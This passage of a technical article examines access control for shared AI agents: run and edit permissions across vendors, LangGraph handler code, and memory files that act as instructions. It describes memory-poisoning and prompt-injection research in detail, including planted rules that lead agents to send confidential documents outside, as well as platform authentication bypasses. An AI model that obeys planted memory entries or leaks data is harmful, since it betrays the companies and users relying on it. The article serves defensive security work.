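| Snowflake Cortex Agents | USAGE | MODIFY | Yes, both | Not mentioned |
| Google Cloud Dialogflow CX | Session access | Edit access | Yes, both, with a condition | Not mentioned |
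| Elastic Agent Builder | Read privilege and access to the agent | Editing privilege and edit access to the agent | Yes, both | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft Azure SRE Agent | Standard User role | Author role | Yes, both | Yes, but the run role can write shared knowledge |
| Solace Agent Mesh | Invoke scope | Builder scopes | Only the run right | Not mentioned |
| Palo Alto Networks Cortex XSIAM | Interact with Agents | Manage Agents or Agents Admin | No; editing covers a user's own agents or all agents | Not mentioned |
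| Mastra Agent Builder | Execute permission | Write permission for stored agents | No | Only a permission to view its configuration |

"Not mentioned" means that the vendor's permissions guide has no rule about memory. The product may not store memory between conversations, or may protect it in some other way.

Five of these eight products let a company grant both rights for a single agent, and other products do too. Notion's *Custom Agents Sharing and Permissions* describes separate levels for interacting with an agent, editing it and having full access, and by default only workspace owners can create agents. Optimizely's *Share agents and manage visibility* distinguishes "Can view", which includes running the agent, from "Can edit". Failing to separate the two rights is therefore common but far from universal. These products are not a representative sample, since a vendor with detailed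 permissions has more reason to publish a detailed guide to them. Protection for memory looks much rarer, as only Fleet's guidance among the eight puts shared memory under the edit right.

An edit level can include more than a company expects. In Notion, anyone who can edit an agent can also read every chat other people have had with it. Optimizely lets editors share an agent with others, whereas Notion reserves sharing for people with full access. Elastic divides the edit right further. An Editor can change an agent's instructions, but changing the list of data-changing operations the agent may carry out without confirmation requires Manager access.

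### What role-based access control can express

Role-based access control does not itself cause these failures. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's model, a transaction includes the data it accesses, so "update agent 7" and "update agent 8" can be separate transactions, and a role can permit the first without the second. Snowflake, a commercial product, supports this with privileges on named agents.

The failures come from the permissions that platforms define and the roles they build from them. Solace's scopes can include an agent's identifier, but its server checks the identifier only when a user runs an agent, not when a user changes one. Foundry has the two permissions that the refund desk needs, but its built-in roles combine them. If a platform's only permission were "manage agents", replacing roles with attributes or relations would not help, because the platform still could not let Bob run the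 refund agent without letting him change it.

Roles do have a practical cost when each agent has its own group of users. Suppose a company has 40 agents and wants to control three levels of access, clone, run and edit, separately for each. It needs

40 × 3 = 120

agent-specific roles, and each new agent adds three more. With relationship-based access control, it needs only three types of relation, such as "can run", and one stored relation for each grant. Bob's permission to run agent 7 is then the record (Bob, can run, agent 7). A forty-first agent requires new records but no new types.

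Roles and relations require a similar number of grants. If ten people have access to each of the 40 agents, at one level each, the company stores 400 grants with either approach. The saving is in the definitions that somebody has to create, name and review, and its size depends on how much the agents' users overlap. If the agents belong to five departments, and everyone in a department has the same access to all its agents, 15 roles are enough. The company would never need more roles than it has users, since it could give each person their own role, but roles would then lose most of their purpose.

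Roles and relations also differ in who can grant them. In Solace, only a super administrator can create or assign roles, so Alice would have to ask one whenever a new colleague joined the refund desk. Granting relations can be easier to delegate, because the platform can let whoever manages an agent decide who else has access to it.

Elastic has added a list of this kind to each agent, although it calls the levels roles. In *Update an agent's access control list*, each entry gives one person the user, editor or manager role on one agent, and every agent has the same three roles. The agent's owner, an administrator or a manager can update the list if they also have the general privilege to manage agents. Each update replaces the whole list, so if two managers make changes at the same time, the later update can erase the earlier one.

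The list can also hold at most 100 entries, each for an individual person. A refund department with 300 staff would not fit, so Alice would have to make the agent Shared, which lets everyone in the space run it. Individual entries make it harder to remove access, too. If the refund desk has a single role, someone only has to take that role away from Bob when he moves to another department. With a separate list for each agent, someone has to find every list he is still on.

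## How a check on one particular agent works

Wherever a company records who may run the refund agent and who may edit it, the server has to check that record on every request. In LangGraph, the developer writes the access rules that do this, called handlers, so the documentation shows the whole check. Handlers work in Agent Server, but according to LangChain's *Add custom authentication*, they do not apply when a company uses only LangGraph's open source library in its own server.

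### From a request to a decision

When Bob's browser sends a request, the server takes four steps:

1. The authentication handler identifies Bob and can add other facts about him, such as his role.
2. The server works out what kind of object the request concerns and what Bob wants to do with it. An attempt to change the refund agent, for example, is the action "update" on "assistants".
3. The server calls the developer's handler for that kind of object and action. It passes two arguments: `ctx`, which describes Bob and his request, and `value`, which holds the data he sent.
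4. The handler returns an answer, and the server applies it.

The handler accepts a request by returning `True` or `None` and refuses it by returning `False`. A Python function returns `None` when it ends without a return statement, so a handler that only writes to a log accepts every request.

A handler can also return a filter, which is a condition on an object's metadata (labels that the server stores with each thread or assistant). Filters make the check resource-specific. Suppose the refund agent has this metadata:

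`{"owner": "alice", "users": ["alice", "bob", "carol"]}`

If the handler returns `{"owner": "bob"}`, the server compares this filter with the metadata of the agent named in the request. The metadata lists Alice as the owner, so the server refuses the request. The handler doesn't have to look up the agent, and one handler can serve 40 agents because each has its own metadata. When Bob searches for agents, the server lists only those that match the filter.

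A filter can test for an exact value or, with `$contains`, test whether a list includes a value. So `{"users": {"$contains": "bob"}}` selects the agents that Bob may use. This is the relation (Bob, can run, agent 7) from relationship-based access control, except that the server keeps it on the agent instead of in a separate table. If M is the object's metadata and the filter has conditions c₁ to cₙ, the object passes only if

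c₁(M) ∧ c₂(M) ∧ … ∧ cₙ(M).

LangChain lists no operator for "or", so a single filter cannot select agents that Bob either owns or may use. That is why Alice, the owner, is also on the list of users. An empty filter has no conditions, so every object passes. LangChain shows developers how to use an empty filter to exempt colleagues who log in through its Studio interface.

### Why only one handler runs

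A developer can write handlers at three levels of detail. LangChain's *auth* gives the order in which the server looks for one:

1. a handler for the exact kind of object and action, such as updating assistants
2. a handler for every action on that kind of object
3. a global handler for everything

If it finds none of these, it accepts the request.

The server stops at the first matching handler, and LangChain confirms that it calls at most one for each event. A specific handler therefore replaces the general one, which may surprise people who expect both to apply. Suppose the company's global handler refuses requests from suspended accounts, and a developer later adds a handler for updating assistants, which checks the owner. The server no longer calls the global handler for these updates, so someone with a suspended account can still change the agents they own.

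It's easy to mistake which handler will run. LangChain's own guide says in one place that the global handler would deal with an update to a thread, although the example just above defines a handler for all actions on threads, which would handle the update instead. A developer who wants a condition to apply everywhere can put it in an ordinary function and call that function from each handler.

Because the server accepts requests by default, a developer who writes only an authentication handler blocks people without a valid login but lets every logged-in user reach every object. Adding a handler for one action restricts only that action.

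OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2328* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes the result of this default in Aegra, another agent server with the same kind of handlers. Aegra's database queries also checked the owner when a user read a conversation, but not when a user started a run. In versions 0.9.0 to 0.9.6, a logged-in user who had the identifier of someone else's thread could run an agent on it, read the conversation and add messages, unless the developer had written a handler to prevent this. Version 0.9.7 added the missing check.

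According to LangChain's *Agent Server changelog*, Agent Server has printed a warning at start-up since version 0.10 that lists the kinds of request no handler covers. But the warning does not appear if the developer has written only an authentication handler, which is the most open configuration.

### A policy for the refund agent

The company wants Bob to be able to start runs of the refund agent but not to update it. A developer who translated that sentence directly into handlers might write this:

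```python
@auth.on.threads.create
async def new_thread(ctx, value):
    value.setdefault("metadata", {})["owner"] = ctx.user.identity

@auth.on.threads.create_run
async def start_run(ctx, value):
    return {"owner": ctx.user.identity}

@auth.on.assistants.read
async def use_agent(ctx, value):
    return {"users": {"$contains": ctx.user.identity}}

@auth.on.assistants.update
async def edit_agent(ctx, value):
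    return {"owner": ctx.user.identity}
```

First, Bob starts a run on his own thread. The server calls `start_run`, which returns a filter for threads that Bob owns. His thread passes because `new_thread` recorded him as its owner when he created it. Since version 0.10, the server also checks whether Bob may read the assistant he wants to run. This check is a separate event with its own handler, `use_agent`. Bob is on the list of users, so the run goes into the queue. A warehouse worker with a valid login who is not on the list would fail the second check.

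On older versions, the server would have accepted the warehouse worker's request because this policy has no handler for searching. Those versions ran the check for reading when a user read an assistant directly, but the check for searching when a user started a run, as GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langgraph-Api package* explains. On newer versions, Bob needs permission to read the agent in order to run it, so he can also fetch its stored configuration, including any prompt kept there. The policy also does not check a run's settings for prompt overrides.

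Next, Bob tries to raise the refund agent's limit to 500 euros. The server calls `edit_agent`, which returns a filter for agents that Bob owns. The agent's stored owner is Alice, so the server refuses the update.

Finally, Bob uses the server's API to write directly to the long-term store. The server looks for a handler for this action, then for one that covers the whole store, then for a global handler. The developer has written none of them, so the server accepts the request. If Carol's runs load text from that part of the store, Bob has made a shared edit, even though the server refused his earlier update.

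| Bob's request | Handlers the server calls | Result under this policy | Result with a global handler that refuses everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a run of the refund agent | `start_run` and `use_agent` | Accepted | Accepted |
| Update the refund agent | `edit_agent` | Refused | Refused |
| Write to the store | None | Accepted | Refused |

The policy has other gaps. The company's sentence did not mention deleting agents, so Bob can delete the refund agent. It did not mention reading conversations either, so he can read Carol's. One more handler closes all these gaps:

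```python
@auth.on
async def refuse_the_rest(ctx, value):
    return False
```

LangChain's *on* recommends starting with a handler like this and then adding specific ones to allow access, an approach Saltzer and Schroeder called fail-safe defaults. Bob then cannot open his own past conversations until someone writes a handler for reading threads. He will notice and complain the same day, whereas a store left open to everyone prompts no complaints.

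Handlers work only if the server calls them and applies their results. LangChain's changelog records that some versions of Agent Server, when using PostgreSQL, did not consistently apply the handlers' filters to run requests that asked the server to create the thread if it did not exist yet. A logged-in user who knew the identifier of another person's thread could start a run on it and see or change the conversation, even if the company's handlers were correct.

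### Why the store needs its own rule

Owner metadata cannot protect the store, because items in the store have none. LangChain's *StorePut* lists four fields for a write: a namespace, a key, the value and optional settings for text search. The namespace is a sequence of labels, such as `("memories", "preferences")`, and works like a folder path. The key identifies an item within it. Developers choose the labels, and one might begin every namespace with a user while another begins with an agent, so the server cannot use a namespace to determine who should have access. LangChain's *Isolate store data per user* explains that all callers share the same namespaces by default.

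For simple chatbots, LangChain suggests a single global handler that writes the caller's identity into each object's metadata and returns a filter for that owner. Until version 0.12, the store's API discarded any filters that handlers returned, so this handler would not have restricted access to the store. Developers who relied on it could have missed this because a global handler appears to cover everything.

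Isolation therefore has to come from the namespace. Let u be the user's identity and (n₁, …, nₖ) the namespace in the request. LangChain describes two methods:

- **Checking:** accept the request only if n₁ = u.
- **Rewriting:** if n₁ ≠ u, replace the namespace with (u, n₁, …, nₖ).

With either method, all of Bob's items are in namespaces that begin with "bob", and all of Carol's are in ones that begin with "carol". Neither user can reach the other's items, provided that identities are unique and do not change. Checking requires the agent's code to include the user in every namespace, whereas with rewriting the code can use `("memories",)` and the server stores Bob's items under `("bob", "memories")`.

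Refusing a wrong namespace is less convenient than rewriting it but looks safer, because it does not depend on the server using the rewritten namespace for the actual operation. According to LangChain's changelog, the server did not use namespaces rewritten by JavaScript handlers until a fix in version 0.15, so the documented pattern failed to keep users' items apart. An earlier release had fixed a similar fault in the operation that writes items.

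The server also has to compare labels exactly. LangChain changed the store's search to match whole labels and to treat the characters `_` and `%` literally. Without whole-label matching, a search limited to the user "ann" might also return items that belong to "anna". The server now rejects labels that contain a period, because someone could use such a label to read or change items in another namespace. A company whose login service identifies people by email address therefore needs a different identifier for its namespaces.

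For the refund desk, a handler that uses checking could look like this:

```python
@auth.on.store
async def own_memory(ctx, value):
    namespace = tuple(value.get("namespace") or ())
    return namespace[:1] == (ctx.user.identity,)
```

Bob and Alice can now each write only to their own namespace, but Alice should also be able to change the shared memory. That memory belongs to the agent, so a rule that gives each user a separate namespace doesn't cover it. LangGraph allows separate handlers for reading and writing, so the company could let everyone on the desk read the agent's namespace and only Alice write to it. The rule would also have to cover deletion, including when someone deletes an item by writing an empty value.

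Such a handler must also find out that Alice owns the agent. The write request does not contain this information. At most, the namespace includes the agent's identifier, which the handler must use to look up the agent's own record.

### Why an update needs two checks

The `edit_agent` handler has a gap because the server tests its filter against the stored agent, but an update can change the fields that the filter tests. According to LangChain's *Patch Assistant*, the server merges metadata from an update into the agent's existing metadata. Alice could therefore send `{"owner": "bob"}` along with a correction to the prompt. The server would accept the update because Alice is still the owner at that point, and every later check would treat Bob as the owner.

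When someone updates an agent, the server merges the metadata in the update into the stored metadata, with new values replacing old ones. Checking only the stored metadata ensures that only the owner can update the agent, but allows the owner to put any name in the owner field. Checking only the merged metadata is worse, because Bob could take over any agent by including `{"owner": "bob"}` in his update. The server would accept the update because the merged metadata would list him as the owner.

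The server should therefore accept an update by user u only if

E(u, M) ∧ C(u, M, M′).

E(u, M) means that u may edit the agent as it stands. C(u, M, M′) means that the update either leaves the fields that control access unchanged or changes them in a way u is permitted to. Creating an agent involves only new values and deleting one involves only old values, so each needs a single check. A write to the store also needs only one check when access depends on the namespace, because writing a new value does not move the item to another namespace.

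Letting Alice give away her own agent can be harmful, because the owner field can affect more than who may edit the agent. 0xn3va found that Agent Builder checked the stored owner but not the new one, so a user could transfer an agent to somebody else's account. This was one step in a 2026 attack that ran an agent as that other person.

The gap matters more once an agent has several editors. Suppose Carol may edit the refund agent while Alice is on holiday. Without a check on the new values, Carol could correct the prompt and, in the same update, add Bob as an editor or remove Alice. Her right to edit the agent would then let her decide who else may edit it. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this chain of permissions.

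In LangGraph the two checks happen in different places, which makes the second easy to forget. LangChain's *AssistantsUpdate* shows that the handler receives the values in the update, while the filter it returns applies to the stored agent. A corrected handler does both:

```python
@auth.on.assistants.update
async def edit_agent(ctx, value):
    if {"owner", "users"} & set(value.get("metadata") or {}):
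        return False
    return {"owner": ctx.user.identity}
```

The handler rejects any update that contains an owner or a list of users, even if the values are unchanged. The server merges metadata, so fields that the update leaves out keep their old values. On a platform that replaces metadata, an editor could erase the owner by leaving the field out, so the handler would have to require the update to include the old value. Alice now needs a separate operation to share the agent with a new colleague, and the company can give that operation its own permission.

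LangChain's owner-only handler avoids the problem with a filter that admits only the current owner. The handler writes the caller's identity into the owner field on every update, but the caller is already the owner, so the field never changes. This works well for an agent with one editor. But if a developer later changes the filter to admit a list of editors and keeps the line that writes the owner, Carol will become the agent's owner the first time she updates it.

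The handler can also protect other fields by checking their new values. An update can switch an assistant to a different graph, which changes the code it runs and possibly its tools. If the company wants Carol to edit only the prompt, the handler can refuse any update that includes a new graph.

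## How memory lets a user change an agent's instructions

The handler for updating the refund agent checks authorisation only for update requests. When Bob corrects the agent in conversation, the agent may save the correction with an ordinary file tool, which doesn't trigger that check. If the platform puts that file into the prompt at the start of every run, the correction becomes part of the agent's instructions. Writing to the file then edits the agent, even if the platform calls the permission "save memory".

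A company can use this to work out who is able to change an agent's instructions for other people. Let Edit(a) be the people with the edit right on agent a, and let f₁ to fₙ be the files that other users' runs can load. For each file f, Write(f) contains everyone who can change it, including anyone who can get the agent to change it by sending a message. The full list is then

Edit(a) ∪ Write(f₁) ∪ … ∪ Write(fₙ).

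The edit right keeps other people out only if everyone in these Write sets is also in Edit(a).

Sharma (2026) argues in *SMSR* that access controls that separate data from instructions don't work for agent memory, because the text an agent retrieves shapes what it does next. An attacker would use the same write path that lets the agent learn. Some companies deliberately use memory in place of prompt editing. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, agents at Netflix keep the corrections that people make during a conversation, so staff don't have to update prompts and skills by hand.

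### Memory files in LangSmith Fleet

LangSmith Fleet, formerly Agent Builder, keeps an agent's instructions among its memory files. Chase (2026) explains in *How we built Agent Builder’s memory system* that LangChain chose files because language models are good at working with them. AGENTS.md holds the core instructions, tools.json lists the tools, and other files hold skills, sub-agents and general knowledge. The files are stored in a PostgreSQL database, which the platform presents to the agent as a file system. The agent can therefore change its instructions by editing AGENTS.md with the same tools it uses for any other file.

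Chase classifies the files using a scheme from research on agents, in which procedural memory holds the rules that determine an agent's behaviour and semantic memory holds facts about the world. AGENTS.md and tools.json count as procedural memory, so LangChain treats the instructions as one kind of memory.

In Chase's example, a user starts with an agent whose AGENTS.md contains only the sentence "Summarize meeting notes." The agent writes paragraphs, the user asks for bullet points, and the agent adds this preference to the file. A week later the user asks for a separate list of action items, and the agent adds that too. By the third month the file has rules for engineering, planning and customer meetings, along with notes on what individual colleagues care about, although the user has never edited it by hand.

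This works well when the person giving the corrections also owns the agent. If a department shared the meeting agent, each person's corrections would change everyone else's summaries.

According to LangChain, Fleet agents can also add and remove their own tools, but cannot change their name, their description or the channels that start them. Chase adds that the platform checks the format of some files. For example, if an agent writes an invalid tools.json, the platform returns an error and does not save the file. A well-formed change passes this check regardless of who asked for it.

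### Where Bob's correction can end up

If the refund agent saves Bob's correction about outlet shoes in his personal memory, it applies the 14-day period when Bob handles a return and still allows 30 days when Carol does. That is inconsistent, but Carol's runs follow the rules Alice approved. Fleet may still have no personal memory, since LangChain's current guide describes only two sources of memory, a single thread's context and the agent's long-term files.

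If the agent saves the correction to a file in its shared memories folder, the correction affects Carol's customers only when the agent opens that file during her run. Two customers with the same shoes could get different answers on the same afternoon, and Alice would find nothing in AGENTS.md to explain why. If the agent adds the correction to AGENTS.md instead, it will be in the system prompt for Carol's next run, next to the 50-euro limit that Alice wrote.

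Unless Bob names a file, the agent chooses where to save his correction. Chase reports that early versions sometimes remembered things they should not have, and wrote too much to AGENTS.md instead of to skill files. LangChain dealt with these problems by improving the prompts, which one person worked on full time. How widely Bob's correction applies therefore depends on a model's judgement about where it belongs. Better prompts improve that judgement, but they can't enforce a rule about who may change which instructions.

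### What run-only users may do

LangChain counts memory as part of the edit right for Fleet agents. Sharing the refund agent with Bob at the run level therefore doesn't give him permission to rewrite it by changing its memory.

LangChain's guides to memory, settings and access don't explain how Fleet applies this rule when the agent does the writing. Fleet could withhold the file tools from Bob's runs, discard the changes afterwards, or rely on someone to reject them. The settings guide lists the system prompt, tools and sub-agents as things that users of a workspace-shared agent cannot modify, but it does not list the memories folder. A company that depends on this rule should test it with a run-only account before sharing an agent widely.

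### Who approves a memory update

By default, an agent in Fleet pauses before saving to its memories folder and waits for a person to accept, edit or reject the update. Chase says LangChain added this step largely to protect against prompt injection, in which an email or other text that an agent reads contains instructions meant to take control of it.

LangChain refers to the approver only as "you". This is clear when the owner is the only user. When Bob is talking to Alice's refund agent, whether approval protects her instructions depends on who approves. Threads are private to the user who started them, even on an agent shared with the whole workspace, so a request that appears only in Bob's thread would never reach Alice. LangChain also describes a central inbox in Fleet where people can review the actions of all their agents, but does not explain in its guide whether Alice's inbox would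 include requests from Bob's runs.

If Bob is the approver, the step still has some value. A customer's email might tell the agent to stop asking for receipts, and Bob would probably notice the proposed memory and reject it. But he would accept his own correction about shoes, and he could edit the proposed text first, which would let him write the shared entry word for word. Approval shows only that somebody agreed to the change, so the server must still check whether that person may update the refund agent, and refuse to save the change if they may not.

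When an agent runs on a schedule, no user may be present to approve changes to its memory. LangChain warns that the agent would pause at every memory update and wait indefinitely, so it advises users to turn approval off by setting "Update memory and instructions" to Auto. Schedules also require fixed credentials, as LangChain's *Agent identity* explains, so an agent set up this way acts through the same accounts regardless of what it has learned or from whom.

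For the refund desk, the risk would come from a nightly run that reads customers' emails. A customer who has no right to run the agent could write that the manager has waived the receipt check. The agent could save this to memory overnight, and Bob's and Carol's runs could use it the next morning. Fleet's guide describes one approval setting for each agent, so turning it off for the nightly run would also turn it off for Bob's conversations. The company could avoid this by giving the nightly work to a separate agent with its own memory.

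### Planting memories through ordinary questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user with no special rights can leave lasting content in a memory that other people rely on. The experiment, known as MINJA (short for "memory injection attack"), used three agents built on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, for online shopping, medical records and multiple-choice questions. Each agent kept past exchanges in one memory bank shared by all users. When a new question arrived, the agent retrieved the three to five most similar exchanges and used them as worked examples.

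The attacker could only send questions and read the answers. The attacker tried to make the agent store misleading examples, so that when somebody later asked about one patient, for instance, the agent would look up a different patient. The researchers mixed the attacker's questions with harmless ones from other users, then tested the agent on new questions about the same patient, product or term. They repeated this for nine pairs of targets in each of six set-ups.

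On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced the intended false reasoning for the memory bank, and 76.8% of the later test questions triggered it again. The rate for test questions ranged from 57.0% on one set of medical records to 98.9% for the GPT-4o shopping agent. On unrelated questions, the shopping and medical agents performed almost as well as before, so routine quality checks might not have revealed the problem, but the question-answering agent's performance fell by ten percentage points.

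The medical and question-answering agents stored every exchange. The shopping agent stored an exchange only if the user was satisfied with the result, so the attacker could in effect approve their own entries, as Bob might in Fleet.

These rates come from small memory banks. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, success on one medical dataset fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but it stayed near 90% on the other medical dataset and near 98% for shopping. In a follow-up, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found a much steeper fall. They tested 50 versions of the attack on one pair of patients. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. With six legitimate records in memory, two of them about the patient in question,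 the rates fell to about 6% and zero. Retrieving ten records at a time instead of three raised them to 38% and 27%.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very hard in a hospital system with millions of records. That seems too confident, because extra records helped little in two of the three cases Dong and colleagues tested. Good records also protect users only where the prompt has room for just a few records, so that good ones can take the place of bad ones. Every run receives the whole of AGENTS.md, so other lines can't keep a bad one out of the prompt. However, Alice can read that file in a minute, while nobody can read thousands of past exchanges that quickly.

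### Newer models

In most of the later tests on models from 2026, the planted text arrives in a document or a tool's output rather than in a user's own message. These tests therefore show how current agents treat memory, but they do not repeat MINJA.

Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested 29 model versions from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with simulated tools. A document disguised as a company rule directed the agent to copy outgoing email to an outside address. In a later session, a user asked the agent for a project update. Seven of the 29 versions sent a confidential document to the outside address in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did so in some runs. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly did not store the rule.

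Leong also found that a stored instruction can do nothing for a long time and still be dangerous. GPT-5.4 never leaked the document in 40 runs when the user asked only for a draft. When the user supplied the content and asked the agent to send it, GPT-5.4 leaked the document in all 20 runs. A company that tested its agent only with requests for drafts would have concluded that the memory was harmless.

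In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), documents caused the publicly available versions of ChatGPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to save the planted memory in 24 of 25 attempts each. Leong's result for Sonnet models seems to conflict with this, possibly because Leong's document ordered the agent to forward email, which a model may be more likely to treat as suspicious than other content. The design of the memory system also matters. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) ran the same kind of test on five memory systems and found that all were susceptible, with large differences between them.

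In 2026, Sharma tested an attack in which a user's own questions led the agent to write the harmful entry into its memory. The attack succeeded in 65.3% of trials without a defence. Ordinary users can probably still plant memories in some current agents, though the success rate for any particular product is unknown.

### Honest corrections that mislead other users

Memory can let one user change an agent's instructions even when nobody is attacking it. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on GPT-4o that shared memory or conversation history between users. One user gave the agent a convention that suited their own work, and then another user asked for something related, without the convention. The tests used only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the earlier conversation.

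One user's convention changed a later user's result in 57% to 71% of runs. In one case, a user explained that "last year" meant the past 12 months, and the agent later applied this definition to a request from a colleague who meant the calendar year. In a simulated Slack workspace, one user agreed with the agent that the busiest channel was only for official announcements. When another user asked the agent to post a survey in the busiest channel, it posted the survey somewhere else.

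The figures show how readily an agent applies one person's rule to everyone. They do not mean that most corrections at a real company would harm somebody, because the researchers wrote the 34 conventions to cause errors if the agent reused them, and picked related tasks to test them on. If the refund agent remembers Bob's correction as "shoes: 14 days" and drops the words about the outlet shop, Carol will turn away customers who are entitled to a refund. She may not find out, because an agent can give a wrong answer without an error message, as happened in 98% of the failures on one of the medical datasets.

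Yang and colleagues also had a language model remove personal conventions from each exchange before the agent stored it. This cut the rate in Slack from 57% to 6%. On the two medical datasets it fell only to 33% and 41%, because the agent had also stored the code it wrote for the first user, which still applied that user's conventions.

### Filtering the text or restricting the writers

A platform can inspect what goes into shared memory or limit who may write to it. Inspection has worked poorly against deliberate attacks. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag malicious questions. With a prompt written for the medical agent, it caught 131 of 135 on one dataset, but none of 135 for the shopping agent. With a general prompt, it caught 53 of the shopping questions but wrongly flagged 34 of 50 harmless medical ones. Sunil and colleagues had models score each entry for trustworthiness. GPT-4o-mini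 rejected all 23 candidate entries, while Gemini-2.0-Flash gave 54 malicious ones the highest possible score.

Sharma argues that no fixed filter that looks only at content can guarantee protection, because a determined attacker can always find fluent, relevant text that passes it. Sharma's defence cryptographically signs every entry that comes through the proper channel, then answers each question several times from random selections of the stored entries and takes the majority result. It reduced the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%. The signatures stop someone who writes directly to the store, but Bob's entries would have valid signatures because he is a legitimate user. Only the random selection limits his influence, and it can't help with a file that every run loads in full.

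Dong and colleagues doubt that permissions would do better, because their attacker uses the agent in the same way as everyone else. That objection applies to a permission to send questions, but not to a rule that Bob's runs may not write to memory that Carol's runs load. Under such a rule, Bob would have to take over another person's account to carry out the attack, a possibility the researchers also raise.

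Anthropic's managed agents can enforce a rule of this kind. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a memory store as a collection of text documents that appears to the agent as a directory. A session can attach up to eight stores, each either read-write or read-only, and the file system rejects writes to a read-only store. Anthropic suggests keeping shared reference material in a read-only store and giving each user or team a separate store that the agent can write to. Bob's correction would then go into his own store, and Alice could add it to the shared store if she agreed. Every change creates a permanent version that she can go back to.

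This protection has to be requested, because stores are writable unless the request that starts the session specifies otherwise. Anthropic warns that an injected instruction could end up in a store that later sessions trust. The company's application therefore has to set the access mode itself and should not let Bob's browser choose it. Anthropic also adds each store's description to the system prompt, so anyone who may change a description can change a small part of the agent's instructions.

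If the memory an agent shares with everyone is read-only, the agent can no longer improve it. Rakuten, a customer quoted in Anthropic's announcement, credits memory with a 97% reduction in first-pass errors. Companies that see such gains will not want to turn off writing to memory, so limiting it to certain people becomes a more attractive option.

ThoughtSpot does this in Spotter with a separate permission for shared memory that also lets its holder set the instructions for a data model. The same people therefore have both powers, as the union at the start of this section requires. Setting instructions for the whole organisation needs a higher privilege, which ThoughtSpot advises customers to give to few people.

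Spotter's newer permission does not cover reference questions and business terms, two older features for teaching Spotter about a company's data, so any user can add or edit them. If Spotter uses one person's definition of "active customer" to answer a colleague's question, that person has made an edit that applies to other users too.

### Prompts in a writable database

Someone who can write to the database where a platform keeps its prompts can change an agent's instructions without the agent's help. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published in March 2026 by CodeWall, a company that sells automated security testing, describes such a case. The target was Lilli, an assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its more than 43,000 employees. According to CodeWall, 22 of the server's operations did not require a login, and one of them treated part of a request as a database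 command. CodeWall's testing agent used that operation to gain read and write access to the production database.

That database also held Lilli's system prompts. CodeWall points out that an attacker could have rewritten them without releasing new software, and so changed the advice that thousands of consultants received. CodeWall does not report changing any prompts itself.

McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said the firm had fixed it within hours. It also said the firm's investigation found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else had accessed client data. The statement does not mention prompts or write access, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* attributes the claim of write access to CodeWall alone. BeyondMachines' *Autonomous agent exploits SQL injection in McKinsey AI platform Lilli* notes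 that CodeWall published no screenshots or evidence of what the database account was allowed to do. The flaw is therefore well established, but the claim about the prompts, though plausible, comes only from CodeWall, which has a product to sell.

CodeWall also claims that a changed prompt leaves no trace in the logs. Whether it does depends on the operator, who can configure the database to log every change to the table that holds the prompts.

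The same weakness can exist without a break-in. An engineer or reporting tool whose account can write to every table in the refund company's database can change Alice's instructions, and no sharing level or handler in the agent platform will prevent it. To reduce the risk, the company can give the part of the platform that handles Bob's messages a database account that can save conversations but not write to the prompts.

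## Internal calls that lose track of the user

A separate database account identifies the component that is writing, but not the user it is writing for. The same problem arises whenever one part of an agent platform calls another. Bob's browser sends his token to the server, which checks it. Later, the refund agent's process may call the same server to load a file, start a sub-agent or save a correction, and that call may not include Bob's token.

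LangGraph has a built-in way to make internal calls. According to LangChain's *get_client*, a client created without a server address first tries to connect in-process, which works only inside Agent Server. Requests made this way don't cross a network, and developers call the client a loopback client. In LangChain's example, one step of an agent uses it to run another agent and wait for the answer. 0xn3va found that Agent Server skipped authentication for these requests and took the user's identity from the process's record of the current user.

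There are good reasons for this shortcut. The caller is the server's own code, outsiders cannot open an in-process connection, and the server has already checked the user at the public entrance. A scheduled run may have no user token to check at all. But the shortcut is safe only if users cannot influence what the internal calls do, and an agent's calls depend on what users write.

### What an internal call can leave out

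Suppose Bob's message leads the agent to request an update to its own instructions. The server should check (Bob, update, refund agent), which is false, but it actually checks (c, update, refund agent), where c is the identity that comes with the internal call. The check protects Alice's instructions only if c is Bob. But the call may have no identity or a service's identity, or the server may read c from stored data that somebody has changed.

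DevGuard's *GHSA-2c9q-c2q9-qgqv* (2026), a security advisory, describes an internal call that carried no user identity. Agent Server can send a message, called a webhook, to an address that the caller specifies in the run request. Before version 0.10, this address could be on the server itself, which then delivered the message through its in-process connection without authentication. One user's request could therefore start a run on another user's thread or change the thread's state, although the server would have refused the same request from outside. The advisory rates the flaw as medium severity and difficult to exploit. It reports no evidence of exploitation, although DevGuard's own risk rating mentions attempts without giving details. Agent Server now refuses to send webhooks to itself unless the operator allows it, in which case it still delivers them without authentication.

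A similar mistake is to trust a request because of where its connection comes from. GitHub's *GHSA xc7w v5x6 cc87* describes a flaw in OpenClaw, a program for running a personal agent. Its optional connection to the messaging app BlueBubbles treated any request from the same machine as authenticated. Many operators put a reverse proxy in front of a server to receive outside requests and pass them on, and a typical proxy made requests from anywhere on the internet appear to be local. OpenClaw removed the exemption in version 2026.2.12 and now requires a secret.

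A service credential identifies the calling component but may not identify the user. In *Chaining service key leakage and path confusion in LangSmith (Resolved)*, 0xn3va explains that LangSmith's components use service keys, which are signed tokens that name a service and an expiry time and can also name a user, a workspace and an organisation. Some internal operations checked that a key was valid but did not restrict the results to the user it named. In November 2025, 0xn3va chatted with a test agent and found such a key in the server's response. A load balancer should have blocked outside requests to the internal operations, but it parsed some URLs differently from the application behind it. Together, these faults gave 0xn3va read and write access to agent deployments in any workspace, including credentials for outside services. LangChain fixed the faults the same day and found no evidence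 of exploitation.

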